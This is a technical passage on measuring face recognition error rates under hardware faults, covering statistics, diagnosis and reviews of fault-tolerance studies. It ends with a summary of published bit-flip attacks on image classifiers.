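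The tester has to compare each person's results under faults with that person's fault-free results, because error rates differ between people even on sound hardware. Biometric researchers call someone a "goat" if a system often wrongly rejects them, and a "lamb" if their template attracts many false matches. Averages over demographic groups are too coarse for this comparison. In a study of natural errors, *Explaining Bias in Deep Face Recognition via Image Characteristics* (2022) found that differences between groups defined by gender or ethnicity alone often disappeared or reversed when the researchers combined the two.

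### How corrected errors hide new ones

A fault can turn a wrong decision into a right one. If it corrects about as many errors as it causes, the error rate hardly changes, even if many decisions are different.

The clearest measurements of this effect come from software changes that disturb a network's values slightly, as a small hardware fault would. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted ImageNet classifiers to 8-bit integers and compared their decisions on 7,854 photographs with those of the original networks. One 8-bit version of ResNet-50 differed from the original on about 320 photographs (4.07%). It corrected 102 errors, introduced 114, and changed one wrong class to another in the remaining 104 or so, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points.

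*HiFA4* (2026), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, expresses the cancellation as

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{errors corrected} - \text{errors introduced}}{\text{number of decisions}}.$$

It's surprising that the two numbers are so close, since a good network has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied this in compressed language models, where up to 13.6% of answers changed while accuracy moved by no more than about two points. They measured the margin, the gap in probability between a model's top two answers. Wrong answers had smaller margins, so a small disturbance changed them more easily. In a 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model, 13.2% of the wrong answers on a general knowledge test changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

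Face verification has only two possible decisions, so every changed decision either corrects an error or causes one. For same-person comparisons, let $a$ be the share that the fault newly rejects and $b$ the share that it newly accepts. Then

$$\text{FNMR}_{\text{fault}} = \text{FNMR}_{\text{natural}} + a - b, \qquad \text{changed decisions} = a + b.$$

In a hypothetical test, a fault-free face recognition system wrongly rejects 50 of 10,000 same-person comparisons. A hardware fault then causes 40 new wrong rejections and corrects 30 of the original 50.

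| | Sound system | Under the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rejections | 50 | 60 |
| FNMR | 0.50% | 0.60% |
| Decisions that differ from the fault-free run | – | 70 (0.70%) |

The fault raises the FNMR by only 0.1 percentage points, but two thirds of the people the damaged system rejects were accepted before the fault.

Cancellation is much less likely to hide false matches caused by a fault. With a natural FMR of one in a million, ten million different-person comparisons contain about ten false matches that a fault could correct and nearly ten million correct rejections that it could turn into false matches. The tester should therefore report changed decisions separately for same-person and different-person comparisons. A combined figure would also depend on the ratio of the two types in the test.

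Counting changed decisions works only if the golden run uses the same software as the faulty run, because decisions changed by any other difference between the runs would also be counted as damage. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a decision-making network can shrink, measures a noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed network with its inputs in different orders and batch sizes. Rane did similar checks and found no changed decisions, even with a different number of processor threads.

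A default setting that rounds numbers more coarsely inside matrix multiplications changed nine of MobileNetV3's 7,854 decisions. Two 8-bit versions of ResNet-50, made by the same procedure but with different sample images, disagreed on 3.44% of photographs. A tester who injects faults into the 8-bit network but takes the golden run (the fault-free reference) from the original 32-bit network would attribute thousands of errors to hardware faults when the conversion caused them.

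### How many comparisons a test needs

False matches are so rare that a small test will usually find none, whether the FMR is acceptable or not. If the true FMR is $p$ and the tester makes $n$ independent comparisons between different people, the chance of seeing no false match is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

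Supporting an FMR of one in a million therefore takes about three million comparisons with no false matches, and the tester has to repeat them for every fault. A campaign with 1,000 faults needs about three billion comparisons. The requirement rises if false matches appear. According to ISO/IEC, 30 errors in $n$ comparisons support a claim of $41/n$, so supporting the same FMR with 30 false matches would take 41 million comparisons.

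Measuring an error rate, rather than showing that it is below a limit, also takes about 30 errors, which let the tester be 90% confident that the true rate is within 30% of the observed one. NIST (2015) pointed out in a talk that a tester who continues until 30 errors appear can't know the size of the test in advance. In a fault campaign, the most dangerous faults reach 30 errors soonest. A fault that raises the FMR to one in a thousand should produce 30 false matches in about 30,000 comparisons. The tester can stop there and run millions of comparisons only for faults that look harmless.

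Most of the cost comes from computing embeddings, because comparing two finished embeddings takes very little arithmetic. With one image each, 2,450 people give

$$\frac{2{,}450 \times 2{,}449}{2} \approx 3{,}000{,}000$$

pairs, but the network has to process only 2,450 images for each fault. This is practical with software injection. It isn't practical with a circuit simulation that takes over an hour for a single layer.

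These three million comparisons are not independent, because each person takes part in 2,449 of them. A single damaged embedding that resembles everyone else's can cause thousands of false matches. Strict independence would require a different pair of people for every comparison, or six million people.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, worked out how much the overlap matters. For $G$ people with one image each, let $V$ be the variance of one comparison's result and $C$ the covariance between two comparisons that share a person. The variance of the measured FMR is

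$$\frac{2}{G(G-1)}V+\frac{4(G-2)}{G(G-1)}C.$$

If all the comparisons were independent, $C$ would be zero and only the left-hand term would remain. Writing $\rho = C/V$ for the correlation, the test is worth as much as

$$n^* = \frac{G(G-1)/2}{1+2(G-2)\rho}$$

independent comparisons. With 2,450 people and a correlation of only 0.01, $n^*$ is about 60,000 instead of three million, and a test with no false matches supports an FMR of one in 20,000.

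The tester can't estimate the correlation from a test that produced no false matches. Fogliato and colleagues recommend a Wilson interval adjusted for dependence, which assumes at least half as many independent comparisons as there are people. With 2,450 people, that minimum is 1,225, which gives an upper bound of about 0.3%. This is the cautious extreme, compared with the optimistic bound of one in a million. ISO/IEC says the correlation in such tests can be low, but it is referring to working systems. A fault that pushes many embeddings in the same direction probably raises the correlation, so a report should state the number of people as well as the number of comparisons.

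Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data many times. If the data contain no false matches, neither does any resample, so bootstrapping wrongly estimates the uncertainty as zero. In tests on mugshots with 50 people at a time, Fogliato and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals missed the true error rate far too often when that rate was close to zero.

### When the full test is unaffordable

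The simplest response is to claim a looser bound on the FMR. If 30,000 independent comparisons under each fault produce no false matches, the FMR under each fault is probably below one in 10,000. This bound is a hundred times looser than one in a million, but it rules out faults that make the system accept everybody.

Spreading the comparisons over many faults does not justify the stronger claim. Suppose the tester makes 3,000 comparisons under each of 1,000 faults and sees no false match in any of the three million. As many as 0.3% of all possible faults could still make the system accept everyone, because a sample of 1,000 might contain none of them. The average FMR over all faults could then be 0.3%.

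The fault-free run can save a lot of work, because it shows which pairs are close to the threshold. Suppose a fault moves each embedding by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, with all embeddings still at length 1. If $u$ and $v$ become $u'$ and $v'$, the score changes by

$$|u'\cdot v'-u\cdot v| = |(u'-u)\cdot v'+u\cdot(v'-v)| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a threshold of 0.4, a fault can change the decision only for pairs that scored between 0.38 and 0.42 in the fault-free run. The tester can run a very large fault-free test once, then process only the images in those pairs under each fault. However, the tester has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from a sample of images, and the bound fails if a fault moves a few unusual faces much further than that estimate.

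Rane's experiments suggest that borderline images are good for detecting when converting a classifier changes its decisions. For each classifier, he picked the 200 images with the smallest margins before conversion. At least one of those 200 decisions changed in each of the 40 converted versions that altered 0.5% or more of the decisions in the main test, and none changed in the 27 versions that altered no decisions in that test. Using 200 random images instead revealed changes in 95% of the 40 versions. In one 8-bit ResNet-50, 51 of the borderline decisions changed, compared with 10 of the random ones.

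Someone testing face recognition could build a similar set from different-person pairs that score just below the threshold and same-person pairs that score just above it. This set can't be used to measure the FMR because it has a much higher share of difficult pairs than real use does. Margins were also less reliable for predicting which decisions would change when the disturbance was large. Many confident decisions changed in the conversions that ruined MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, so testers still need a random sample as well as the borderline set.

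How to divide the comparisons among faults depends on where the faults occur. One wrong weight damages thousands of embeddings, but a transient fault in an activation damages only one image's embedding. Comparing that embedding with those of 2,449 other people gives an FMR that depends more on the photograph than on the fault. For transient faults, it makes more sense to use a different image for each injection and report the share of injections that cause any false match.

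Choosing faults more cleverly, as Bires and colleagues do, also saves time. *ISimDL* (2023) uses importance sampling, which more often picks the faults that are most likely to matter and then corrects the result for this bias. Neither method reduces the number of face comparisons needed for each fault.

### How natural and hardware errors differ

A wrong decision looks the same whatever caused it, but natural and hardware errors tend to follow different patterns. Each pattern has exceptions.

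| Property | Natural error | Hardware error | Hard case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it follows | The image | The state of the machine | A fault that only worsens dark images |
| Who is affected | Mostly independent between users | Often everyone who uses the device | A flipped bit in one template |
| Test results | A representative test set predicts the rate | Absent from tests on sound hardware | A chip that was already defective during the test |
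| Effect of the threshold | Moving it trades FMR against FNMR | Moving it may not help | A shift that a new threshold would cancel |
| Duration | Survives a reload | Often lasts until a reload | A defective multiplier |

A fault may disturb embeddings slightly, with no effect on well-lit faces but enough to push a dark image's match score below the threshold. *SER-FIQ* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason to expect this. It describes running each face image through a network 100 times with random parts switched off and measuring how far the embeddings moved. The images whose embeddings moved most were the hardest to recognise, and discarding them lowered the error rate on the rest. The parts were switched off deliberately and near the end of the network, so the experiment only suggests how hardware faults behave. If the pattern holds, a border gate with damaged hardware will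 reject travellers mainly at dusk, and the operator will blame the lighting. The same saved images would pass on an undamaged gate, which would show that darkness alone is not the cause.

A dirty lens or a failing camera sensor is also specific to one machine, but it spoils the image before the classifier receives it, so the saved image will fail on every other machine too.

A damaged template affects only the user it belongs to, so the resulting errors can look like those of someone whose face is naturally hard to recognize. Natural errors can also cluster. Low sun shining into the camera may cause a run of rejections for half an hour, and twins can match each other every day for years. A cluster of errors is therefore a reason to investigate the machine, but it doesn't prove that the machine is faulty.

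**Errors already present in the test.** If the processor was defective when the tester measured the natural error rate, the fault-free baseline contains hardware errors, and the tester will later count them as natural. Running the baseline on two machines of the same type and comparing the embeddings would expose most such defects. Testers can also mistake natural errors for hardware errors. For example, a test set of adults doesn't predict the natural error rate for children, so a rise in errors at a school may have nothing to do with the hardware.

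**Moving the threshold.** In the corrupted-bias example, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.94 would restore every correct decision for people who enrolled after the fault. People with older templates would need a threshold of about 0.13, so no single value works for both groups. Changing the threshold has no effect on decisions where the score is NaN. Even when a new threshold helps, the system will make wrong decisions again as soon as a reload removes the fault.

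Reloading the network does not remove every hardware-induced error. A defective multiplier can fail on particular input values and give the same wrong answer for the same photograph after every reload. On that machine, the error looks like a natural one, and the only way to distinguish them is to run the photograph on a second machine. A corrupted template also remains after a reload, until the person enrols again or the operator restores a backup.

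### The combined error rate

In service, a face classifier spends most of its time in a sound state and perhaps a little in a damaged one. If $q$ is the share of comparisons that it makes while damaged, then

$$\text{total FMR} = (1-q)\times\text{natural FMR}+q\times\text{FMR under fault}.$$

Suppose the natural FMR is one in a million and a fault makes the system accept everyone for one hour a year. If comparisons are spread evenly over the year, $q$ is 1/8,760, and

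$$\text{total FMR} = \left(1-\frac{1}{8{,}760}\right)\times 10^{-6}+\frac{1}{8{,}760}\times 1 \approx 0.000115.$$

The total is about 115 times the natural rate. It would be twice the natural rate if the fault lasted only a millionth of the year, or about 32 seconds.

| Fault | Share of comparisons affected | FMR under fault | Total FMR compared with natural |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everyone in one comparison in a billion | 0.000000001 | 1 | 0.1% higher |
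| Accepts everyone for 32 seconds a year | 0.000001 | 1 | 2 times |
| Accepts everyone for one hour a year | 0.000114 | 1 | 115 times |
| Raises the FMR to 1 in 10,000 for one hour a year | 0.000114 | 0.0001 | 1% higher |
| Raises the FMR to 1 in 10,000 all year | 1 | 0.0001 | 100 times |

A transient fault that affects one comparison in a billion hardly matters, even if it always causes a false match. The same bit flip becomes serious if it stays in memory. If a dangerous flip happens once in ten years on average and lasts three and a half days until the next reload, $q$ is about 0.00096 and the total FMR is about 960 times the natural rate.

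The FNMR is much less sensitive because it starts far higher. With a natural FNMR of 0.5%, a fault that rejects everyone for one hour a year raises the total to 0.511%, an increase of about 2%. If the system accepted everyone for that hour instead, the FMR could be multiplied by 115.

The weight $q$ should be the share of relevant comparisons made while the fault is active, which may differ from the share of time. At a border gate, nearly all travellers are who they claim to be, so an hour of accepting everyone does no harm unless an impostor arrives during it. If the fault is active only while the gate is closed, $q$ is zero. An attacker who can cause or notice the fault will arrive while it is active, so $q$ for that attacker is close to 1.

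An average over many devices can also mislead. If one door reader in 1,000 permanently accepted everyone, the fleet's FMR would be about one in a thousand, but no single door would have that FMR, since 999 would work normally and one would admit anyone. A company can add a term to the formula for each kind of fault, but it should report the worst device separately.

### Diagnosing a suspicious error

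When a face classifier makes an odd-looking error, the operator should first save the evidence, because restarting the device may erase it. The useful items are the probe image, the template, the score, the software version and a checksum of the weights in memory. A checksum is a short number computed from all the stored bits, and it almost always changes if any bit does. Face images are personal data, so the law may limit what the operator can keep.

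1. Rerun the saved image on the same machine several times. A score that changes between runs indicates a transient or intermittent fault, provided that the software normally gives identical results.
2. Run the same image and a copy of the same template on another device of the same type, with the same software. If the error disappears, the original machine is suspect.
3. Reload the weights on the suspect machine without restarting anything else, and run the image again. If the error disappears, a stored weight was probably wrong. Comparing the saved checksum with the correct one can confirm it.
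4. Compare the machine's recent similarity scores with older ones and with those from a neighbouring machine. A histogram that has shifted for everyone suggests a shared cause, while an unchanged one suggests a problem with one image or template.

| Rerun on the same machine | Another machine | After reloading the weights | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error disappears | No error | – | Transient or intermittent fault |
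| Error repeats | No error | Error disappears | Wrong bit in the weights |
| Error repeats | No error | Error repeats | Defective circuit, or a damaged copy of the weights in storage |
| Error repeats | Same error | Error repeats | Natural error, damaged template or software problem |

If both machines make the same error, the operator can compute a new template from the enrolment photograph. If the new template gives a different result, the old one was damaged or came from different software. Software is a plausible cause whenever the errors began after an update. Rane's 8-bit conversions involved no hardware fault, yet they changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of decisions in the cases where accuracy stayed about the same.

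The second machine must be of the same type for a similar reason. In an experiment Rane cites, one 8-bit network ran on seven kinds of hardware, and its decisions were identical only between machines that used the same routines for integer arithmetic.

The reload test can give a misleading result when a memory cell is stuck, because the software may put the weights at a different address the second time. The error then disappears although the cell is still defective, and it may return after a later restart. The histograms can also miss a fault that raises scores between strangers, because a verification system in normal use compares people almost entirely with their own templates and so logs few of those scores. The operator can collect more of them by running a fixed set of saved faces through the machine and comparing them all with one another.

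Intermittent faults are the hardest to confirm. One of the defective GPUs at ByteDance failed about once in a hundred million attempts, so a thousand clean reruns would be almost no evidence that it was sound. For faults that occur more often, error counts over a longer period are more useful. If ten gates each handle 10,000 travellers a week with an FNMR of 1%, each should wrongly reject about 100 people a week, give or take 10 or 20. A count of 160 at one gate needs an explanation, which could be a faulty processor or backlight from a window behind the travellers. The operator can bypass the camera by feeding saved images into that gate. If the embeddings match the fault-free ones bit for bit, the operator should check the lighting first.

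## What tests of accidental faults on face classifiers have found

Researchers have rarely tested face recognition on faulty hardware. The closest experiment used real memory faults, but its network only classified whether a picture showed a face. Other studies either applied a training method from face recognition to pictures of digits and clothes, or ran face recognition on unusual hardware without reporting how many bits were wrong.

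### Face detection on a chip with failing memory

Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017), in *MATIC*, built a 65-nanometre chip for small neural networks and tested it on four tasks, including face detection on the MIT CBCL face database. They lowered the voltage of the weight memory, which was rated for 0.9 V. At room temperature, the first wrong bits appeared at 0.53 V, and every read failed at about 0.4 V.

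| Memory voltage | Face detection error, ordinary training | Face detection error, adapted training | Digit error, ordinary training | Digit error, adapted training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 V | 12.5% | – | 9.4% | – |
| 0.50 V | 33.6% | 15.6% | 70.7% | 13.0% |
| 0.46 V | 47.7% | 15.8% | 84.0% | 15.6% |

With ordinary training, the faults added 21.1 percentage points to the natural error rate of face detection at 0.50 V and 35.2 points at 0.46 V. Adapted training removed about 85% of that increase at 0.50 V and 91% at 0.46 V.

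At 0.46 V, both the face detection and digit reading networks had lost more than 90% of their advantage over random guessing. Face detection looks sturdier in this table because it has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, compared with 90% for digits.

The paper's headline result is an 18.6-fold reduction in the increase in error, averaged over the four tasks. The reduction for face detection is 6.7-fold, the smallest of the four.

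These faults were far denser than those in the earlier low-voltage examples. At 0.50 V, 28% of the memory cells were stuck at 0 or 1. About half of them would have held the right value anyway, so about 14% of the stored bits would have been wrong, compared with 0.07% on the VC707 board at 0.54 V.

### How the adapted training works

The two halves of a memory cell are never perfectly balanced. At low voltage, reading the cell can flip it to a value that depends on the imbalance, and the cell then keeps that value. The wrong bits are scattered randomly over the chip but are the same on every read, so training can compensate for them.

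1. At the chosen voltage, the engineers write known values to every memory address and read them back. They record the position of each failing bit and the value it takes.
2. Before each training step, the software rounds every weight $w$ to the memory's number format, written $Q(w)$, and forces the failing bits to their recorded values:

$$m = \big(Q(w)\ \text{AND}\ B_{\text{and}}\big)\ \text{OR}\ B_{\text{or}}.$$

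The mask $B_{\text{and}}$ sets bits to 0 and $B_{\text{or}}$ sets bits to 1, so $m$ is the weight that the chip would really use.

3. The software measures the network's error $J$ with the damaged weights and corrects them:

$$w_{\text{new}} = m - \alpha\frac{\partial J}{\partial m} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the weight that rounding removed. Without $\varepsilon$, corrections smaller than half a rounding step would vanish every time.

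A chip that stores weights as 8-bit multiples of 0.01 stores a weight of 0.05 as 00000101. If the memory cell holding the bit worth 16 always reads 1, the chip uses 00010101, or 0.21, instead. Training can compensate for the faulty cell by changing other weights until the network's output is close to correct again.

The result applies to one chip at one voltage. Temperature also changes which cells fail, so Kim and colleagues used eight of the weakest usable cells in each weight memory as a warning. A controller lowers the voltage until one of these cells fails, then raises the voltage by one step. They ran the chip at temperatures from −15 °C to 90 °C, but their published voltage record comes from a robot arm calculation, not the face task.

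Using this method for face recognition would also make it harder to share templates between devices, because each device would need its own network, and separately trained networks generally give the same face different embeddings. A template from one door reader would probably not work on another. A phone would be less affected, because it enrols and checks its owner on the same chip.

### Why detection results don't cover recognition

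The detection network was built for face detection (whether a picture contains a face), not recognition (whose face it is). It had 400 inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output, with about 3,200 weights in total. The smallest FaceNet has more than 1,300 times as many. The detection network computed no embedding and compared nothing with a template, so its error rate can't be converted into an FMR or an FNMR.

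The published error rate doesn't separate missed faces from false detections. At a border gate, a missed face would count as a failure to capture, while a false detection would send a patch of background to the recognition network. Even with adapted training, the detector was wrong on about one in six or seven pictures, so the experiment is better evidence about memory faults than about usable face detectors.

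### Triplet networks: faults during training

FaceNet learned to compare faces from triplets of images. *Fault Tolerant Triplet Networks for Training and Inference* (Wang, Niknia and colleagues, 2022), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, studied hardware faults in networks trained this way. It used four general image sets, none of them for face recognition: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). A second small network sorted each embedding into one of ten classes, so the results are closed-set accuracies.

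During training, three copies of the network share the same weights. The anchor and positive copies process two images of one class, and the negative copy processes an image of another. If $d_+$ is the distance from the anchor's embedding to the positive one and $d_-$ is the distance to the negative one, the training loss is

$$L = \max(d_+ - d_- + C,\ 0),$$

where the margin $C$ is usually 1. Training tries to bring the loss down to zero. On sound hardware, it can do this only by placing images of different classes far enough apart.

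A stuck neuron in the negative copy provides a shortcut. Suppose its first output is stuck at 0. Training can then make the network produce the embedding $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ for every picture. The anchor and positive embeddings are identical, so $d_+ = 0$. The negative copy would produce the same embedding too, but its first output can't leave 0, so $d_- = 1$. The loss is

$$L = \max(0 - 1 + 1,\ 0) = 0.$$

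Training stops because there is no error left to correct, but the network can't tell any two pictures apart, so a face verifier using it would accept everyone.

Outputs stuck at 1 or −1 are worse because they can prevent the network from learning anything. The other outputs usually start near 0, so the stuck one makes $d_-$ about 1 before training begins, and the loss can then already be zero.

In simulations, a few stuck neurons in the negative copy could reduce accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Faults in early layers did less harm because the later layers weakened their effect on the distance. In the anchor and positive copies, accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points even when 90% of the last layer's neurons were stuck at 0.

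The failure requires the copies to run on different hardware, or at least to fail differently. If the same output were stuck at the same value in all three copies, it would add nothing to either distance. A developer should also notice the problem before release, because testing the finished network on a few strangers would show that it treats everyone as a match.

Wang and colleagues proposed two remedies. For neurons stuck at 0, they added a penalty on large anchor outputs, which makes the shortcut expensive. For neurons stuck at 1 or −1, they measured $d_-$ at the start of training and widened the margin to

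$$C' = C + 2\lfloor d_- \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With these changes, the negative copy tolerated faults about as well as the other two, although the wider margin cost some accuracy.

### Triplet networks: bit flips after training

After training, the system needs only one copy of the network, and Wang and colleagues flipped bits in that copy's 32-bit floating-point weights. They flipped either one bit in each of ten weights or ten bits in a single weight, and repeated each test 10,000 times. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

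| Image set | One flip in each of ten weights | Same, with parity | Ten flips in one weight | Same, with parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3.77 | 0.12 | 2.46 | 0.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.16 | 0.10 | 2.61 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46 | 0.09 | 1.93 | 0.04 |
| SVHN | 2.97 | 0.09 | 2.03 | 0.05 |

The networks had about 1.5 million weights, or roughly 50 million bits, so ten flips were a very low bit error rate. Some runs probably had much larger losses than the averages. Ten random flips hit at least one top exponent bit in about 27% of runs. If those runs accounted for all the damage on MNIST, they would have lost about 14 points on average.

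The preprint attributes the losses to flipped exponent bits, because 97.2% of the noticeable losses in the ten-weight tests involved at least one. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since ten random flips include an exponent bit 94% of the time anyway. The parity results are more convincing, because protecting only the exponent bits removed nearly all the loss.

A parity bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The scheme computes a parity bit for the eight exponent bits of each weight and stores it in place of the lowest fraction bit, so it needs no extra memory. The weight 0.05 has the exponent 01111010, which contains five ones, so its parity bit is 1. If a fault flips the top exponent bit, the exponent contains six ones and no longer matches the stored parity bit. The system then replaces the weight with zero, which is much closer to 0.05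 than the faulty value of about $1.7 \times 10^{37}$.

A single parity bit cannot detect two flips in the same exponent because they cancel out. For that case, the scheme stores eight check bits, one for each exponent bit, in place of the lowest eight fraction bits. This change reduced accuracy by less than 0.001% on fault-free hardware. On average across the four image sets, one parity bit removed 96.76% of the accuracy loss from flips in ten weights, and the eight-bit version removed 97.74% of the accuracy loss from ten flips in one weight.

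Another protection method in the comparison was more effective than single parity, leaving a loss of 0.007 points or less. The preprint attributes this result to different methods in its text and its table.

The result may not carry over to a modern face network. The tested networks used the activation function tanh, which keeps every output between −1 and 1, so even a very large faulty weight cannot push a neuron's output outside that range. ReLU has no upper limit, so the same bit flip could do more damage without protection. Replacing a weight with zero also changes the embedding slightly, and nobody measured how many comparisons with older templates that would affect.

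Wang and colleagues also tried stochastic computing, which represents a number by the share of ones in a long string of bits. Every bit counts equally, so one flip in a 32-bit string covering −1 to 1 changes the value by 1/16. Extra flips barely affected accuracy, but short strings made the arithmetic less precise even without faults.

### Face recognition chips that run at low voltage

Several research chips run face recognition on very little power. Jeon, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *A 23mW face recognition accelerator in 40nm CMOS with mostly-read 5T memory*, used older statistical methods instead of a deep network. *A 0.62mW ultra-low-power convolutional-neural-network face-recognition processor* (2017) criticised that design's accuracy and presented a neural network chip for wearable devices. The chip could unlock a phone or keep a record of the people the device's owner meets.

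The journal version, *A Low-Power Convolutional Neural Network Face Recognition Processor* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2018), describes a 65-nanometre neural network processor running at 0.46 V. Together with its camera chip, it used 0.62 milliwatts to process one face a second and reached 97% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. The abstracts of both versions report only final accuracy as a measure of recognition quality and give no bit error rate.

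The memory in Yoo and colleagues' chip may have had no wrong bits at all, so their result does not prove that face recognition tolerates low-voltage faults. They used a seven-transistor memory design in a processor meant to run at 0.46 V with a slow 5 MHz clock. The chip in *MATIC* was also made in 65-nanometre technology, and at 0.46 V its ordinary face detector was barely better than chance, but Kim and colleagues had lowered the voltage of standard six-transistor cells until they failed.

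The 97% figure doesn't show whether the low voltage caused faults either, because the missing 3% could include both natural errors and hardware errors. Running the same faces through the same chip at a higher voltage would separate the two. If the embeddings were identical at both voltages, the low voltage would have caused no visible faults, and the 3% would be natural errors.

### Faces on a memristor array

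Yao, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Face classification using electronic synapses*, trained a face classifier directly on a memristor array with 1,024 cells. The network's single layer connected 320 inputs, one for each pixel of a 20-by-16 image, to three outputs, one for each person, so it used 960 cells. They trained it on nine photographs from the Yale Face Database and tested it on 24 others.

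The researchers set the cells either by applying voltage pulses and checking each cell until it reached the required conductance, or by applying one pulse without checking. They also tested the same network on a conventional computer.

| Test | Array, with checking | Array, without checking | Conventional computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training rounds needed | 10 | 58 | – |
| New photographs identified | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
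| Noisy images identified | 88.08% | 85.04% | 91.48% |

The test on new photographs was too small to rank the methods. With 22 correct answers out of 24, the true accuracy could be from about 73% to 99%. For the noise test, the researchers made 9,000 images by giving random values to between 1 and 100 pixels of the training photographs, so the test measured how well the network recognised altered versions of pictures it had already seen.

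The researchers tested noise in the pixels but didn't inject faults into the cells. In a one-layer network, each output is a sum of pixels multiplied by weights, so either a wrong pixel or a wrong weight can change it. But a noisy pixel affects all three outputs for one picture, while a stuck cell affects one person's output for every picture. The network might then never pick that person, or always pick them, and a test with random pixel noise wouldn't reveal this.

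On noisy images, the gap between the array and the computer was 3.4 points when the cells were checked and 6.4 points when they were not. This gap reflects the hardware. Imprecisely set cells are a likely cause, since checking them reduced the gap. The system was a closed-set classifier, so these results do not give a false match rate or a false non-match rate.

### No measured FMR or FNMR under injected faults

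A limited search up to October 2026 found no published study that measures the FMR and FNMR of a modern face embedding network under injected faults. The search may have missed one, and companies that sell face recognition may have run such tests privately.

Recent fault research has concentrated on other questions. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) studies random faults in networks with some of their weights removed. *AFarePart* (2025) covers dividing a network among accelerators, and *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) covers protecting the weights by rescaling them.

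Studies of similar networks can assume very different faults. *AFarePart* concentrates on the lowest bits of weights stored as integers, while *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* gives every bit the same chance of flipping. In an 8-bit weight, the root-mean-square error from flipping a random bit is about fifty times the error from flipping the lowest one, so a network that tolerates flips in the lowest bits could easily fail when any bit can flip.

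Results on general images also can't show how far the false match rate would rise. Suppose scores average 0 for two different people and 0.75 for the same person, both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is 0.475. A fault then adds a little noise that raises both standard deviations to 0.11. The last row of the table is for a system that picks the best match among ten enrolled people without a threshold.

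| Measure | Sound hardware | With the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FMR | 1 in a million | About 8 in a million |
| FNMR | 0.30% | 0.62% |
| Closed-set accuracy, ten people | Above 99.999% | Above 99.999% |

False matches become eight times as common and wrong rejections double, while the closed-set test result barely changes. Real scores don't exactly follow a normal distribution, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a general image study that reports no loss of accuracy would fit either column.

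General results don't show which part of a face network is weakest. Li, Hari and colleagues found the last layers most vulnerable in three image classifiers. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* cites work on convolutional networks in which the early layers were more fragile. The most vulnerable layers seem to depend on the network and the kind of fault, so a company that protected only the last layers of its face network might leave weaker ones exposed.

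The effects of the number format are a safer guide because they don't depend on the network's task. A tester can use them to choose which bits to flip first, but still has to measure the resulting FMR and FNMR on the face classifier.

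## Testing against faults caused on purpose

Neutrons flip bits at random, but an attacker can look for the few bits whose flips most increase the network's errors. A face classifier that still works after thousands of random flips may therefore fail after a dozen chosen ones.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan compared random and chosen bit flips in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier with about 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Flipping 13 chosen bits lowered its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among a thousand classes. A test with 100 random flips has about one chance in 72,000 of hitting any of those 13 bits.

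They focused on integer weights because floating-point weights are too easy to attack. In their simulations, flipping the top exponent bit of a single randomly chosen weight could ruin ResNet-18.

The number of bit flips an attack needs depends partly on the search for which bits to flip. Five searches on an 8-bit ResNet-32, each using a different sample of CIFAR-10 images, found sets of 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips that reduced the network to guessing. A tester should repeat the search and report the lowest count as an upper limit on what an attacker would need, since a better search might find a smaller set.

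### Three aims

An attacker may want to ruin the network's overall accuracy, make it misclassify one class, or plant a hidden trigger. A trigger is a pattern, such as a small coloured patch, that changes the network's output only for images that contain it.

The 13-flip attack ruined the whole network. Rakin, He and colleagues (*T-BFA*, 2020) attacked only one class, making ResNet-18 label every hen in ImageNet as a goose. Wang, Roy and Fei (*BridgeHammer*, 2026) planted a trigger in ResNet-20 on a real computer.

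| Aim | Network and data | Flipped bits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General collapse | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 13 of 93 million | Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1% |
| One class misread | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 27 of 88 million | All hens became geese; accuracy on other images was 59.35% |
| Hidden trigger | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 70 of about 2.1 million | 89.7% of images with the trigger got the attacker's answer; accuracy on normal images fell from 90.5% to 82.8% |

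The two narrower attacks both reduced accuracy noticeably. One left ResNet-18 at 59.35%, about ten points below the usual figure for that model, and the trigger attack lowered ResNet-20's accuracy by nearly eight points. Running a fixed set of images and comparing the results with the golden run would probably have exposed both.

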